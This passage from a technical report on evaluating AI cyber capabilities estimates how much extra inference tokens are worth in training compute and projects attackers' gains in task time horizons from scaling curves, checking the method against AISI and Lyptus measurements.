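To convert a FLOP rate into a token rate, let g be the number of OOM by which the cost per token rises for each OOM of training compute. A small model that matches one with 1 OOM more training uses 1/s_FLOP more OOM of FLOP than the larger model. Its tokens are also g OOM cheaper, so it uses 1/s_FLOP + g more OOM of tokens. Turning that upside down gives:

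s = s_FLOP / (1 + g × s_FLOP)

With g = 0.5 (the square-root rule), a FLOP rate of 1 becomes a token rate of 0.67, and a FLOP rate of 0.5 becomes a token rate of 0.40. For r = 1.30 and a FLOP rate of 1, this correction lowers the margin from 1.30 OOM to 0.87 OOM.

For current models g is probably smaller. Roberts and colleagues found that once they counted the compute used for repeated sampling, the best use of a training budget was a much smaller model trained on far more data. Ruiloba Portilla analyzed public benchmark runs and found developers moving the same way. The ratio of model size to the size that older scaling laws recommend falls to about 0.58 of its previous value each year.

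His data include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times the training compute (0.95 OOM). For each token, the smaller model activates only 3.6 billion of its parameters and the larger only 5.1 billion. By the 2N rule, the larger model uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token (0.15 OOM), which puts g at about 0.16. At that value, a FLOP rate of 1 becomes 0.86 and a rate of 0.5 becomes 0.46. The correction is well worth making for the 2023 estimates but matters less for modern pairs like this one.

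### Compute-equivalent gains

Another group started with a finished model, improved it, and worked out how much extra training would have done the same job. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. (Villalobos is one of the team.) They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C.
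2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The improvements include tools such as calculators and web browsers, better prompts, scaffolds (programs that organise a model's work, for instance into an agent), ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Most of the surveyed improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase.

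Alongside each gain, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more the improved model costs to run, as a multiple of its own normal cost. That is the baseline an evaluator needs. Dividing the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the cost gives a rate:

- Chain-of-thought prompting gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks at about 10 times the inference cost, so s is about 0.95.
- A verifier, a second model that rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best one, gave more than 26 on mathematics problems at 200 times the cost, so s is about 0.61.
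- LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions, gave more than 10 on a set of programming problems at about 80 times the cost, so s is about 0.53.

These rates are rough. The team ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' results, which often gave only a lower bound. For example, GPT-3.5 running inside LATS beat an ordinary GPT-4, which the team estimated had used ten times the training compute, so the gain is at least tenfold. Other choices push the estimates upwards. The chain-of-thought figure comes from tasks that suit the technique, and the team found smaller gains with more recent models. The verifier also needed some fine-tuning, which accounts for part of its gain.

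The conversion to s fails when a tool improves performance without extra inference compute. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute on several benchmarks. Its inference compute didn't increase, so calculating s would mean dividing by the logarithm of 1, which is zero. These gains belong in the evaluator's estimate of elicitation, along with the agent improvements from the previous section, not in r.

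Compute-equivalent gains for reasoning models need similar care. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the gain from the early ones at around tenfold on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks. That gain combines the effects of new training and longer answers. If a reasoning model used 10 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, the implied rate would be 1, and if it used 100 times as many, 0.5. Neither rate would apply to an attacker today, who would be giving more tokens to a model that already reasons.

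### Public benchmark runs in 2026

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla worked out a more recent rate as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had proposed international limits on training compute. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with public results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

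He sorted the runs into bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and into eight bands by number of output tokens. He averaged the ten highest scores in each combination, which gave one curve of score against tokens for each level of training compute. For GPQA, he then read off the number of tokens at which each curve reached 70%. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, compared with 1.6 million for models trained with about 10^24.

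Ruiloba Portilla reports this as 1.4 OOM of inference for 1 OOM of training. The token counts give a different number:

1,600,000 / 111,300 = 14.4, and log10(14.4) = 1.16

With a gap of 1.4 OOM, a factor of 25, the smaller models would have needed 2.8 million tokens. He attributes the 1.4 to these two crossing points in his appendix, but his data support 1.16. (Someone may have mistaken a factor of 14 for 1.4 OOM, but that is a guess.) The correction raises s from 0.71 to 0.86. At r = 1.30, it raises the margin from 0.93 to 1.12 OOM, a factor of 1.6 in effective compute.

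He says his result is in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, who estimate that 1 OOM of training is worth 1 to 2 OOM of inference. But their figure is in FLOP and his is in tokens. His 1.16 OOM of tokens is only 0.66 OOM of FLOP if g is 0.5, and 1.0 OOM if g is 0.16. Either way, inference is worth at least as much in his data as at the end of their range most favorable to it, 1 OOM. He lists the use of tokens in place of compute as a limitation.

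The 0.86 figure is also uncertain for other reasons. Two models in bands an OOM apart could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOM in training compute, which would put s between 0.43 and 1.30. For most closed models, the training compute is an estimate. The figure also comes from one score level on one benchmark. On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about one OOM more tokens than models trained with 10^24 to 10^25, which gives a rate of about 1.

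A bigger problem is that the ten best runs at 1.6 million tokens probably come from different models than the ten best at 100,000, even within one band of training compute. Newer models tend to use more tokens and to score higher at any token count. Some of the rise along each curve therefore reflects better models, which makes extra tokens look more effective for the smaller models than they would be for any one of them. The rate for a single model is probably somewhat lower than 0.86.

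The two gpt-oss models avoid this problem. Both have low and high settings for how long they reason, and the analysis uses the four combinations to estimate each slope separately:

gain per OOM of training = (large model's score − small model's score) / 0.954

gain per OOM of inference = (score on high − score on low) / OOM of extra tokens

The training slope compares the two models at the same setting, and the inference slope compares two settings of one model. Dividing the inference slope by the training slope gives an exchange rate. The inference slope is the right numerator because the model stays the same while its tokens increase. For the training slope, the two models may use different numbers of tokens at the same setting, so an evaluator who copies the design should compare them at the same number of tokens.

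The inference slopes depended heavily on the benchmark. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per OOM of tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla attributes this to the smaller model keeping up on easier tasks while the larger one makes better use of tokens on harder and longer ones. If the training slope on SciCode is about the same for both models, their exchange rates also differ by a factor of about five, so they cannot both lie between 0.5 and 1, a range that covers only a factor of two.

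### Pre-training and reinforcement learning

The rate depends on which stage of training supplies the compute. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then practises tasks and receives rewards for success (reinforcement learning). Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reviews an estimate that Ord made from charts OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. On that evidence, matching 100 times the inference would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning, and s would be 4/2, or 2.

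The data are thin, according to Epoch AI's article. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on their compute axes, the slopes are based on only a few points, and better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then.

A rate of 2 would also be hard to use, because scaling curves normally count all of a model's training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. For a model like that, ten times the reinforcement learning compute raises total training compute by a factor of only 5.5, or 0.74 OOM. Applying a rate of 2 to a scaling curve in total compute would therefore overstate the margin.

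### The rates side by side

Ord's range of 0.5 to 1, in the essay for Forethought, summarizes work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson and adds no new measurement. In the later version, Ord says that 10 times more inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, with gains often levelling off after a few orders of magnitude. The 0.7 in his formula is close to the geometric mean of 0.5 and 1.

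Some writers round the rate up to 1. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson the view that a model with twice the training compute and half the inference compute performs equally well. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also uses one for one, and says it drops the original "somewhat more than" for simplicity. Both rely on the same 2023 survey, so citing them as separate support for a rate of 1 would count that survey again.

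That Epoch AI article shows that a developer who minimises total compute for a given performance should divide it between inference and training in the ratio s to 1. It then compares OpenAI's output, about 36 trillion tokens a year according to its chief executive Sam Altman, with training on around 10 trillion tokens, each taking about three times as much compute to process. The resulting ratio of 36 to 30 would imply a rate of 1.2 in FLOP. Companies allocate compute for many other reasons, so this is only a sign that s is not far from 1.

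The table gives each rate as implied by its source's figures, then converts it to a rate for tokens using values of g from 0.16 to 0.5.

| Source | Domain | Inference unit | Baseline | s | s in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | FLOP | best agent at each budget | 0.85 | not applicable |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | most language tasks | FLOP | larger model's run | 0.5 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.86 |
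| Villalobos and Atkinson | reasoning in steps | FLOP | larger model's run | 0.67 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | answers cheap to check | FLOP | larger model's run | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | AlphaCode example | FLOP | small model's own run | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Davidson and colleagues | mathematics, coding, reasoning | multiple of normal cost | same model's own run | 0.53 to 0.95 | 0.53 to 0.95 |
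| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA | output tokens | different models, ten best runs | 0.86 (0.71 as stated) | 0.86 |
| Epoch AI, on Ord's estimate | AIME | relative compute | reinforcement learning only | about 2 | not comparable |

Apart from the AlphaCode example and the reinforcement-learning estimate, the token rates run from 0.40 to 0.95. A working range of 0.5 to 1 covers most of these rates and matches Ord's summary. The conversion to tokens supports a slightly lower range, but most of the evidence behind it dates from 2023 or earlier. Newer models seem to gain more from extra tokens, which is a reason to keep the upper end at 1. For the modest attacker with r = 1.30, the range gives a margin of 0.65 to 1.30 OOM.

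The range applies to lengthening runs by one or two orders of magnitude on tasks where extra tokens still help. For the well-funded attacker's thousand attempts, the nearest published rate is 0.40 to 0.71, which is for answers that are easy to check and is based on results from program-writing systems that are now several years old.

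## How does extra effective compute become a projected capability?

At Ord's rate of 0.7, the modest attacker's extra tokens are worth 0.91 OOM of effective compute. To compare that with a risk threshold, an evaluator has to use the scaling curve to convert it into a success rate or a time horizon. The evaluator mainly needs the curve's slope b, the gain in measured capability per OOM of effective compute. AISI's cyber tests suggest that the time horizon doubles about 2.2 times per OOM, and other data mostly give between 1.5 and 2.5 doublings.

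### What the curve has to hold fixed

Every model on the curve should attempt the same tasks, with the same scaffold and the same token limit. Otherwise the slope includes gains unrelated to effective compute. AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. It accepts that this understates the newest models' capabilities in order to keep results comparable over time.

Changing the token limit between tests can badly distort the slope. AISI estimates that the current frontier's horizon is about seven times longer at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, a gain of 2.8 doublings. Suppose an evaluator tested last year's best model at 2.5 million tokens and this year's at 50 million. AISI's trend at a fixed limit implies about 2.6 doublings in a year, but the evaluator would measure 5.4, more than twice the correct slope. The projection would then count the gain from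 extra tokens twice.

The curve also has to be measured at the same token limit as the evaluator's own test. AISI reports that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move, and newer models gain more from the extra tokens. A curve measured at 50 million tokens is therefore steeper than one measured at 2.5 million, and an evaluator who tested at 2.5 million tokens needs the flatter one. If the slope at the fixed limit stays the same while newer models gain more from extra tokens, the exchange rate must be rising, and a rate estimated from older models would be too low.

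The slope b describes an average over many tasks, so an evaluator can't use it to predict whether a better model would solve a particular task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, newer models scored worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 percent of tasks.

### Testing a family of models

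Developers often release several sizes of a model that they trained in the same way. An evaluator can give every size the same test and plot the results against training compute. The algorithms are the same for every size, so ten times the training compute is also ten times the effective compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They compared training compute with METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks over about 4 OOM. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

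time horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.454

Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, which is 1.5 doublings.

The line flattens for the largest models. Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by counting the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which gave a slope of 0.454. Even after this correction, a curve whose slope fell as compute grew fitted slightly better than a straight line. The team inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

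Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Using three generations of Llama models, they estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 0.39 units per OOM. They also found that capability predicts METR's time horizon fairly well:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

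Multiplying 0.39 by 3.69 and dividing by ln 2 gives 2.1 doublings per OOM. The three generations separately give 2.2, 2.5 and 1.5. The lowest figure comes from Llama 3.1, which Ho and colleagues regarded with some suspicion but had no strong reason to exclude. Llama 3.1 also supplied part of the data behind Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 1.5, so the two low estimates are not independent.

A frontier developer could repeat this with its own smaller models. Outside evaluators would struggle, because they rarely know how much compute each model used. They would also have to leave out distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs and so benefit from compute outside their own training run.

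### Dividing a trend by the growth in effective compute

An evaluator that has tested the best models as they came out can use the trend over time instead. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The slope is the yearly growth in the horizon divided by the yearly growth in effective compute:

12 / 4.7 = 2.55 doublings per year

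log10(5 × 3) = 1.18 OOM of effective compute per year

b = 2.55 / 1.18 = 2.2 doublings per OOM

The 5 is the yearly growth factor in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6.

The 3 is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same performance. It is much less certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83 and gives its own extrapolated figure of 2.1 for the same years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5. Ho and colleagues estimate 6, with a range of 1 to 50, and about 9 if they follow the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

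| Yearly algorithmic gain | Source | Growth in effective compute (OOM per year) | b (doublings per OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 1.02 | 2.5 |
| 3x | rounded from the 2024 estimate | 1.18 | 2.2 |
| 3.5x | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.24 | 2.1 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.48 | 1.7 |
| 9x | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 1.65 | 1.5 |

All five rows use AISI's trend and fivefold growth in training compute. The algorithmic gain enters b through a logarithm, so tripling the gain from 3 to 9 lowers b by only about 30%.

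The AISI trend doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out a single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or a slope between 2.0 and 2.5 doublings per OOM. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate cyber study with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With the same 1.18 OOM a year, that gives 1.8 doublings per OOM.

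### Growth that the compute figures miss

The growth rates may not describe the models that set AISI's trend. Epoch AI's fivefold rate applies to the models that used the most compute, which are not always the most capable. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article on GPT-5's training compute, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which implies growth of at most about 1.55x a year.

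Better post-training (the training that follows pre-training, including reinforcement learning) made up much of the difference. Epoch AI attributes a gain of roughly tenfold, or 1 OOM, to the first reasoning models. That equals nearly a year of growth at the 15-fold rate. The 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress does not include post-training.

For AISI's models, 5x is probably too high for annual compute growth and 3x too low for algorithmic growth. The errors partly cancel because the slope depends only on the product of the two rates. Compute growth of 1.55x and algorithmic growth of 9x would give 14x a year, close to the 15x from 5x and 3x. That match is partly luck, but it shows that an evaluator should choose the two rates together, for the same models and the same years.

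The higher algorithmic estimates are also partly circular. Whitfill and colleagues divided the growth of the time horizon by the slope from their model families to get the total growth in effective compute, then subtracted the growth in training compute. Adding the training compute back and dividing the same horizon trend by the total therefore recovers the family slope of 1.5. The table gives 2.1 in that row only because AISI's cyber horizon has grown faster than the software horizon that Whitfill and colleagues used. Ho and colleagues also use a family slope to subtract the effect of compute. These rows are therefore weak evidence that the trend method and the family method agree.

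Some gains may come from sources that neither growth rate includes. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, an improvement that probably used little extra training compute. Developers may also train models specifically on security work, which would raise a cyber horizon more than it raised general capability. If half of AISI's trend came from sources like these, b would be 1.1 instead of 2.2, and the projection would overstate what extra effective compute can do.

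Even the separation between compute and algorithms is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, measured on a log scale, to two changes that help larger models more: the switch from an older architecture to the transformers used in today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If that is right, the same algorithm gives a larger efficiency gain at 10^26 FLOP than at 10^23, and no single yearly rate describes both. Ho and colleagues assumed a single rate because they lacked the data to test for a difference.

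### Straight lines for horizons, S-curves for scores

Measuring b in doublings per OOM assumes that each OOM multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple mechanism that would produce this. Suppose a task has n steps, and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task it can complete with probability q has

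n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and any error fails the task, it has an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task. Halving the error rate doubles this 80% horizon to 44 steps. Error rates typically fall as a power of training compute, so the horizon rises as a power of compute. This is a simplification, because real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, but it predicts that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. That matches AISI's November 2025 estimate of an eight-month doubling time for both.

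A benchmark score can't follow a straight line for long, because it can't go above 100%. Ho and colleagues use a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. If p is the score as a fraction, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + c × OOM of effective compute

The left side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, and c is the logit slope. With an illustrative slope of 1.5 per OOM, a margin of 0.91 OOM adds 1.365 to the logit. A model that scores 30% has a logit of −0.847, so its projected logit is 0.518, which corresponds to a score of 63%.

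A straight line drawn at the measured score gives a different answer. Its slope is c × p × (1 − p), or 0.315 per OOM at 30%, so the projection is 30% + 0.91 × 31.5 points = 59%. The table shows both calculations for a low score and a high one.

| Measured score | Logistic projection | Straight-line projection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 11% |
| 30% | 63% | 59% |
| 95% | 99% | 101% |

The straight line underestimates the gain by about half at a low score, where an evaluator might feel safest, and gives an impossible result at a high score.

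The projection depends partly on the assumption that the curve is logistic. Fogelson and colleagues derive a slightly different S-curve from the chance of getting every token in an answer right. If that curve passes through 30% with the same steepness as the logistic curve, it projects 58% for the same margin. The evaluator can't tell which curve is right from one measured score, and so needs results from several models, preferably some weaker and some stronger than the one under test.

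The projection also depends on the score from guessing. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 30% is barely above chance. When the curve is rescaled to run from 25% to 100%, the same slope and margin raise the score from 30% to only 41%. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can similarly lower the maximum score below 100%.

An evaluator also has to decide whether a score or a horizon better describes the danger. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the two can describe the same ability and still lead to opposite conclusions about the value of more compute. In the example, the same margin adds 33 points to a score of 30% but fewer than 4 points to a score of 95%, while on a log-linear curve it always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The score is more relevant if an attacker needs the model to do one fixed task, such as reproducing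 a known vulnerability, and the horizon is more relevant if the harm grows with the length of the operation the model can carry out.

### METR's evenly spaced levels

METR designed its 2024 level score so that developers could fit a scaling law to it and extrapolate. Each level covers tasks four times as long as the one below. METR wanted the scale to be "evenly-spaced", so that one more level would mean about the same increase in capability anywhere on it.

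Because the score weights every level equally, new tasks change only the average within their own level, and the expected score stays the same. An evaluator can therefore improve the test without redrawing the curve or resetting the thresholds. If METR had instead counted the fraction of tasks solved, adding a batch of easy tasks would have raised every model's score.

One level is two doublings of the time horizon, so a slope of 2.2 doublings per OOM is 1.1 levels per OOM. METR's cautious rule allowed for a fourfold scale-up, or 0.6 OOM. At this slope, that would add about 0.65 levels and lengthen a one-hour horizon to about 2.5 hours. This conversion is rough because the slope comes from cyber tasks at a fixed success rate, while METR's score covers a broader mix of tasks.

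METR acknowledged that nobody had verified that its score rises smoothly with effective compute. Later results from Whitfill and colleagues offer some support for a smooth rise, though they calculated the horizon differently. METR also had only one or two tasks in the top two levels, where a projection for a strong model would fall.

The score can also be a poor starting point for extrapolation when a model's success rates across task lengths are unusual. In one of METR's examples, a model solves only 70% of tasks that take 4 to 14 minutes but 20% of those that take 64 to 256 hours. The formula gives it a horizon of 2.8 hours, which METR says to treat as misleading because the model does relatively badly on the first few levels and relatively well on the month-long tasks.

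METR also conceded that going from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than going from 70% to 80%, though its score weights them equally. On a logistic curve with a logit slope of 1.5 per OOM of effective compute, going from 1% to 10% takes 1.6 OOM, while going from 70% to 80% takes 0.36.

### Reading past the end of the curve

When an evaluator tests an older model, newer models may already cover the part of the curve used for the projection. For a model at the frontier, E + m lies beyond every model on the curve. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding 0.91 OOM to that through training compute alone would require about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

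The curve could bend either way beyond that point. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that a straight line would project too much, but past progress gives a reason to expect it to project too little. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast based on data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because reasoning models had just arrived. Capability on their scale rose by 0.35 units a year before a break in spring 2024 and by 0.69 a year after it.

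AISI's estimates have moved just as much. Its November 2025 doubling time of eight months implies a slope of 1.3 doublings per OOM, assuming the same growth in effective compute. Three months later, its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which implies a slope of 2.2. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a faster trend. AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". An evaluator who uses b should therefore state the period it comes from and recalculate it when new models are released.

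The test suite also limits which projections can be checked, because AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview already solves all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. If a projection gives a horizon of 20 hours, no task in the suite can confirm it, and the evaluator can only conclude that the model would probably solve everything in it.

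## What does the whole calculation look like, and does it match a measured case?

Suppose an evaluator tests a frontier model on self-contained cyber tasks, allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and finds an 80% time horizon of two hours. The evaluator expects an attacker to spend 50 million tokens per attempt. With Ord's exchange rate of 0.7 and a slope of 2.2 doublings per OOM, the calculation is:

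1. Budget ratio: r = log10(50 million / 2.5 million) = 1.30
2. Margin: m = 0.7 × 1.30 = 0.91 OOM, or about eight times the effective compute
3. Gain in horizon: 2.2 × 0.91 = 2.0 doublings
4. Projected horizon: 2 hours × 2^2.0 = 8 hours

The evaluator would report that the model handles two-hour tasks in the test and could probably handle eight-hour tasks for this attacker. If the frontier's effective compute grows by 1.18 OOM a year, the margin equals about nine months of progress.

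This table repeats the calculation at both ends of the working range:

| Exchange rate s | Margin (OOM) | Equivalent effective compute | Doublings | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 4.5x | 1.4 | 5.4 hours |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 8.1x | 2.0 | 8.0 hours |
| 1 | 1.30 | 20x | 2.9 | 14.5 hours |

The steps also collapse into one formula:

projected horizon = measured horizon × 2^(b × s × r)

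The calculation uses the slope and the exchange rate only as a product, which in the central case is 1.54 doublings per OOM of tokens. Measuring the horizon at two token budgets can therefore check the product, but not s or b separately.

### How AISI measured the same increase

AISI ran its narrow cyber tasks at both budgets and estimated that the frontier's 80% horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14.

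The design is a token sweep, in which the evaluator calculates a success rate for every budget from low to high. To avoid a separate run for each budget, McFadyen and colleagues give a model one long run, record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, and count the run as a success only at budgets at least that large. A run that succeeds after 8 million tokens is a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 50 million. These "token-censored" success rates assume that a model with a 50-million-token limit spends its first 2.5 million tokens as it would under a 2.5-million-token limit, which may not hold if the model knows its limit and paces itself.

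In the cyber runs, the agent could summarise its earlier work when it filled its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. It received feedback from the test when it succeeded, but no hints about partial progress.

To turn success rates into a horizon, AISI uses a penalised logistic fit. In general, such a fit draws an S-shaped curve of success against task length:

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(human time)

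Here α sets how likely the model is to succeed on a task that takes a person one hour, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 80% success the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so with time in hours the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). The penalty discourages extreme values of the fitted constants. Without it, the curve for a model that solves almost every task may not fall to 80% at any sensible length.

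AISI had already met that problem in its earlier article on the pace of cyber progress, where it described time horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap as "impossible to calculate". A penalty can still produce an estimate, but the fewer failures there are in the data, the more the estimate depends on the penalty.

A small change in success rate can also change the horizon substantially. If β were 0.5 (an illustrative value), raising the success rate on tasks at the horizon from 80% to 87% would double the horizon, and lowering the rate to 71% would halve the horizon.

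AISI took the rise from 2 to 14 hours from a trend fitted to frontier models. According to The Decoder, the models tested included GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. AISI also reports that one recent frontier model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. This second result is easier to trust because 4 hours is well within the range of task lengths.

### The exchange rate implied by the measurement

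A rise from 2 to 14 hours is a factor of 7, or 2.81 doublings. Rearranging the formula gives the exchange rate that would have predicted it:

s = log2(14 / 2) / (b × r) = 2.81 / (2.2 × 1.30) = 0.98

This is at the top of the published range of 0.5 to 1. At Ord's rate of 0.7, the method projects 8 hours, missing 0.8 of the 2.8 doublings gained. An evaluator relying on it would have told decision-makers that the attacker's model could do work that takes an expert about one working day, when AISI's estimate was nearly two.

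Lyptus Research, whose cyber study gave a slope of 1.8 doublings per OOM, provides a similar case with its tests of GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens. The table compares the three measurements with the method's projections, using b = 2.2 throughout.

| Measured case | Increase in tokens | Measured horizon | Projection at s = 0.7 | Implied s |
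|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, frontier trend | 20x | 2 to 14 hours | 8.0 hours | 0.98 |
| AISI, one recent model | 20x | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 2.7 hours | 0.90 |
| Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex | 5x | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 1.14 |

The projection is too low in all three cases. Using Lyptus's own slope of 1.8 would raise the implied rate for GPT-5.3 Codex further, to 1.4. The cases are not fully independent, because the two AISI results share a task suite and every row uses a slope derived from AISI's trend.

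The results are mixed, even in cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests of a model labelled Model E on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens improved performance negligibly, although the model regularly reached its limit. The central estimate would have projected a horizon 1.4 times as long. Doubling is a small increase, but the result shows that a model can reach its token limit and still gain little from a higher one, in which case the exchange rate is close to zero.

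### Why agents may gain more than question-answering models

Extra tokens can help an agent by letting it finish longer work or by improving its performance on work it already had room to finish. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two, and its author expects returns well below one to one over a large range of budgets, particularly in domains where answers are easy to check. In the post's example, the horizon doubles for every eightfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, a 20-fold increase would lengthen a two-hour horizon to 5.4 hours, the same as the projection at s = 0.5. AISI's frontier estimate doubled for every 2.9-fold increase in tokens.

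Part of the difference probably comes from long tasks that the agent could do but that the small budget cut short. Most published exchange rates come from exam questions, programming problems and games, where a model can often give some answer within a small budget, so applying those rates to agents will tend to understate the gain. Both kinds of gain matter to an evaluator worried about an attacker, since the attacker benefits from either.

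Results on individual tasks support this explanation. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. Each task therefore goes from unsolved to solved over a fairly narrow range of budgets. The average success rate rises smoothly with budget because these ranges differ between tasks.

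This limits what the equivalence between tokens and training compute can mean. Even if the current model with 50 million tokens had the same horizon as a model with eight times the effective compute and 2.5 million tokens, the two would probably solve different tasks. The second model might run out of tokens on a task as long as The Last Ones, but it might also solve tasks that the current model can't solve at any budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would unlock.

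### How much the comparison can support

The implied exchange rate depends heavily on the slope b, because the measurement fixes only the product of the rate and b. The slopes of 1.5 to 2.5 from the previous section give implied rates of 1.44 to 0.86. AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, which produced the slope of 2.2, predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. For models released over the past year, The Decoder gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the same budget of 2.5 million tokens. If effective compute still grew by 1.18 OOM a year, b would be 3.4 to 4.6 and the implied rate would fall to 0.47 to 0.63.

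With that slope, the error at s = 0.7 changes direction, and the method would project 17 to 37 hours, well above AISI's 14. But effective compute may also have grown faster over that year. If it grew by between 20 and 60 times, the slope would be about 3.1 and s = 0.7 would match the measurement exactly. Growth of that size is not implausible, since fivefold growth in training compute and ninefold growth in algorithmic efficiency would together give 45-fold growth. The measured case therefore can't settle whether s is closer to 0.5 or 1 until someone measures the growth in effective compute for the same models.

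The 14-hour horizon is also longer than the suite's longest task, which is 12 hours. The fitted curve is still above 80% at that point, so the horizon depends on the curve's shape beyond the data. Five runs on each of the six tasks of eight hours or more would give 30 runs on long tasks. Even if all the runs were independent, 24 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 66% to 94%.

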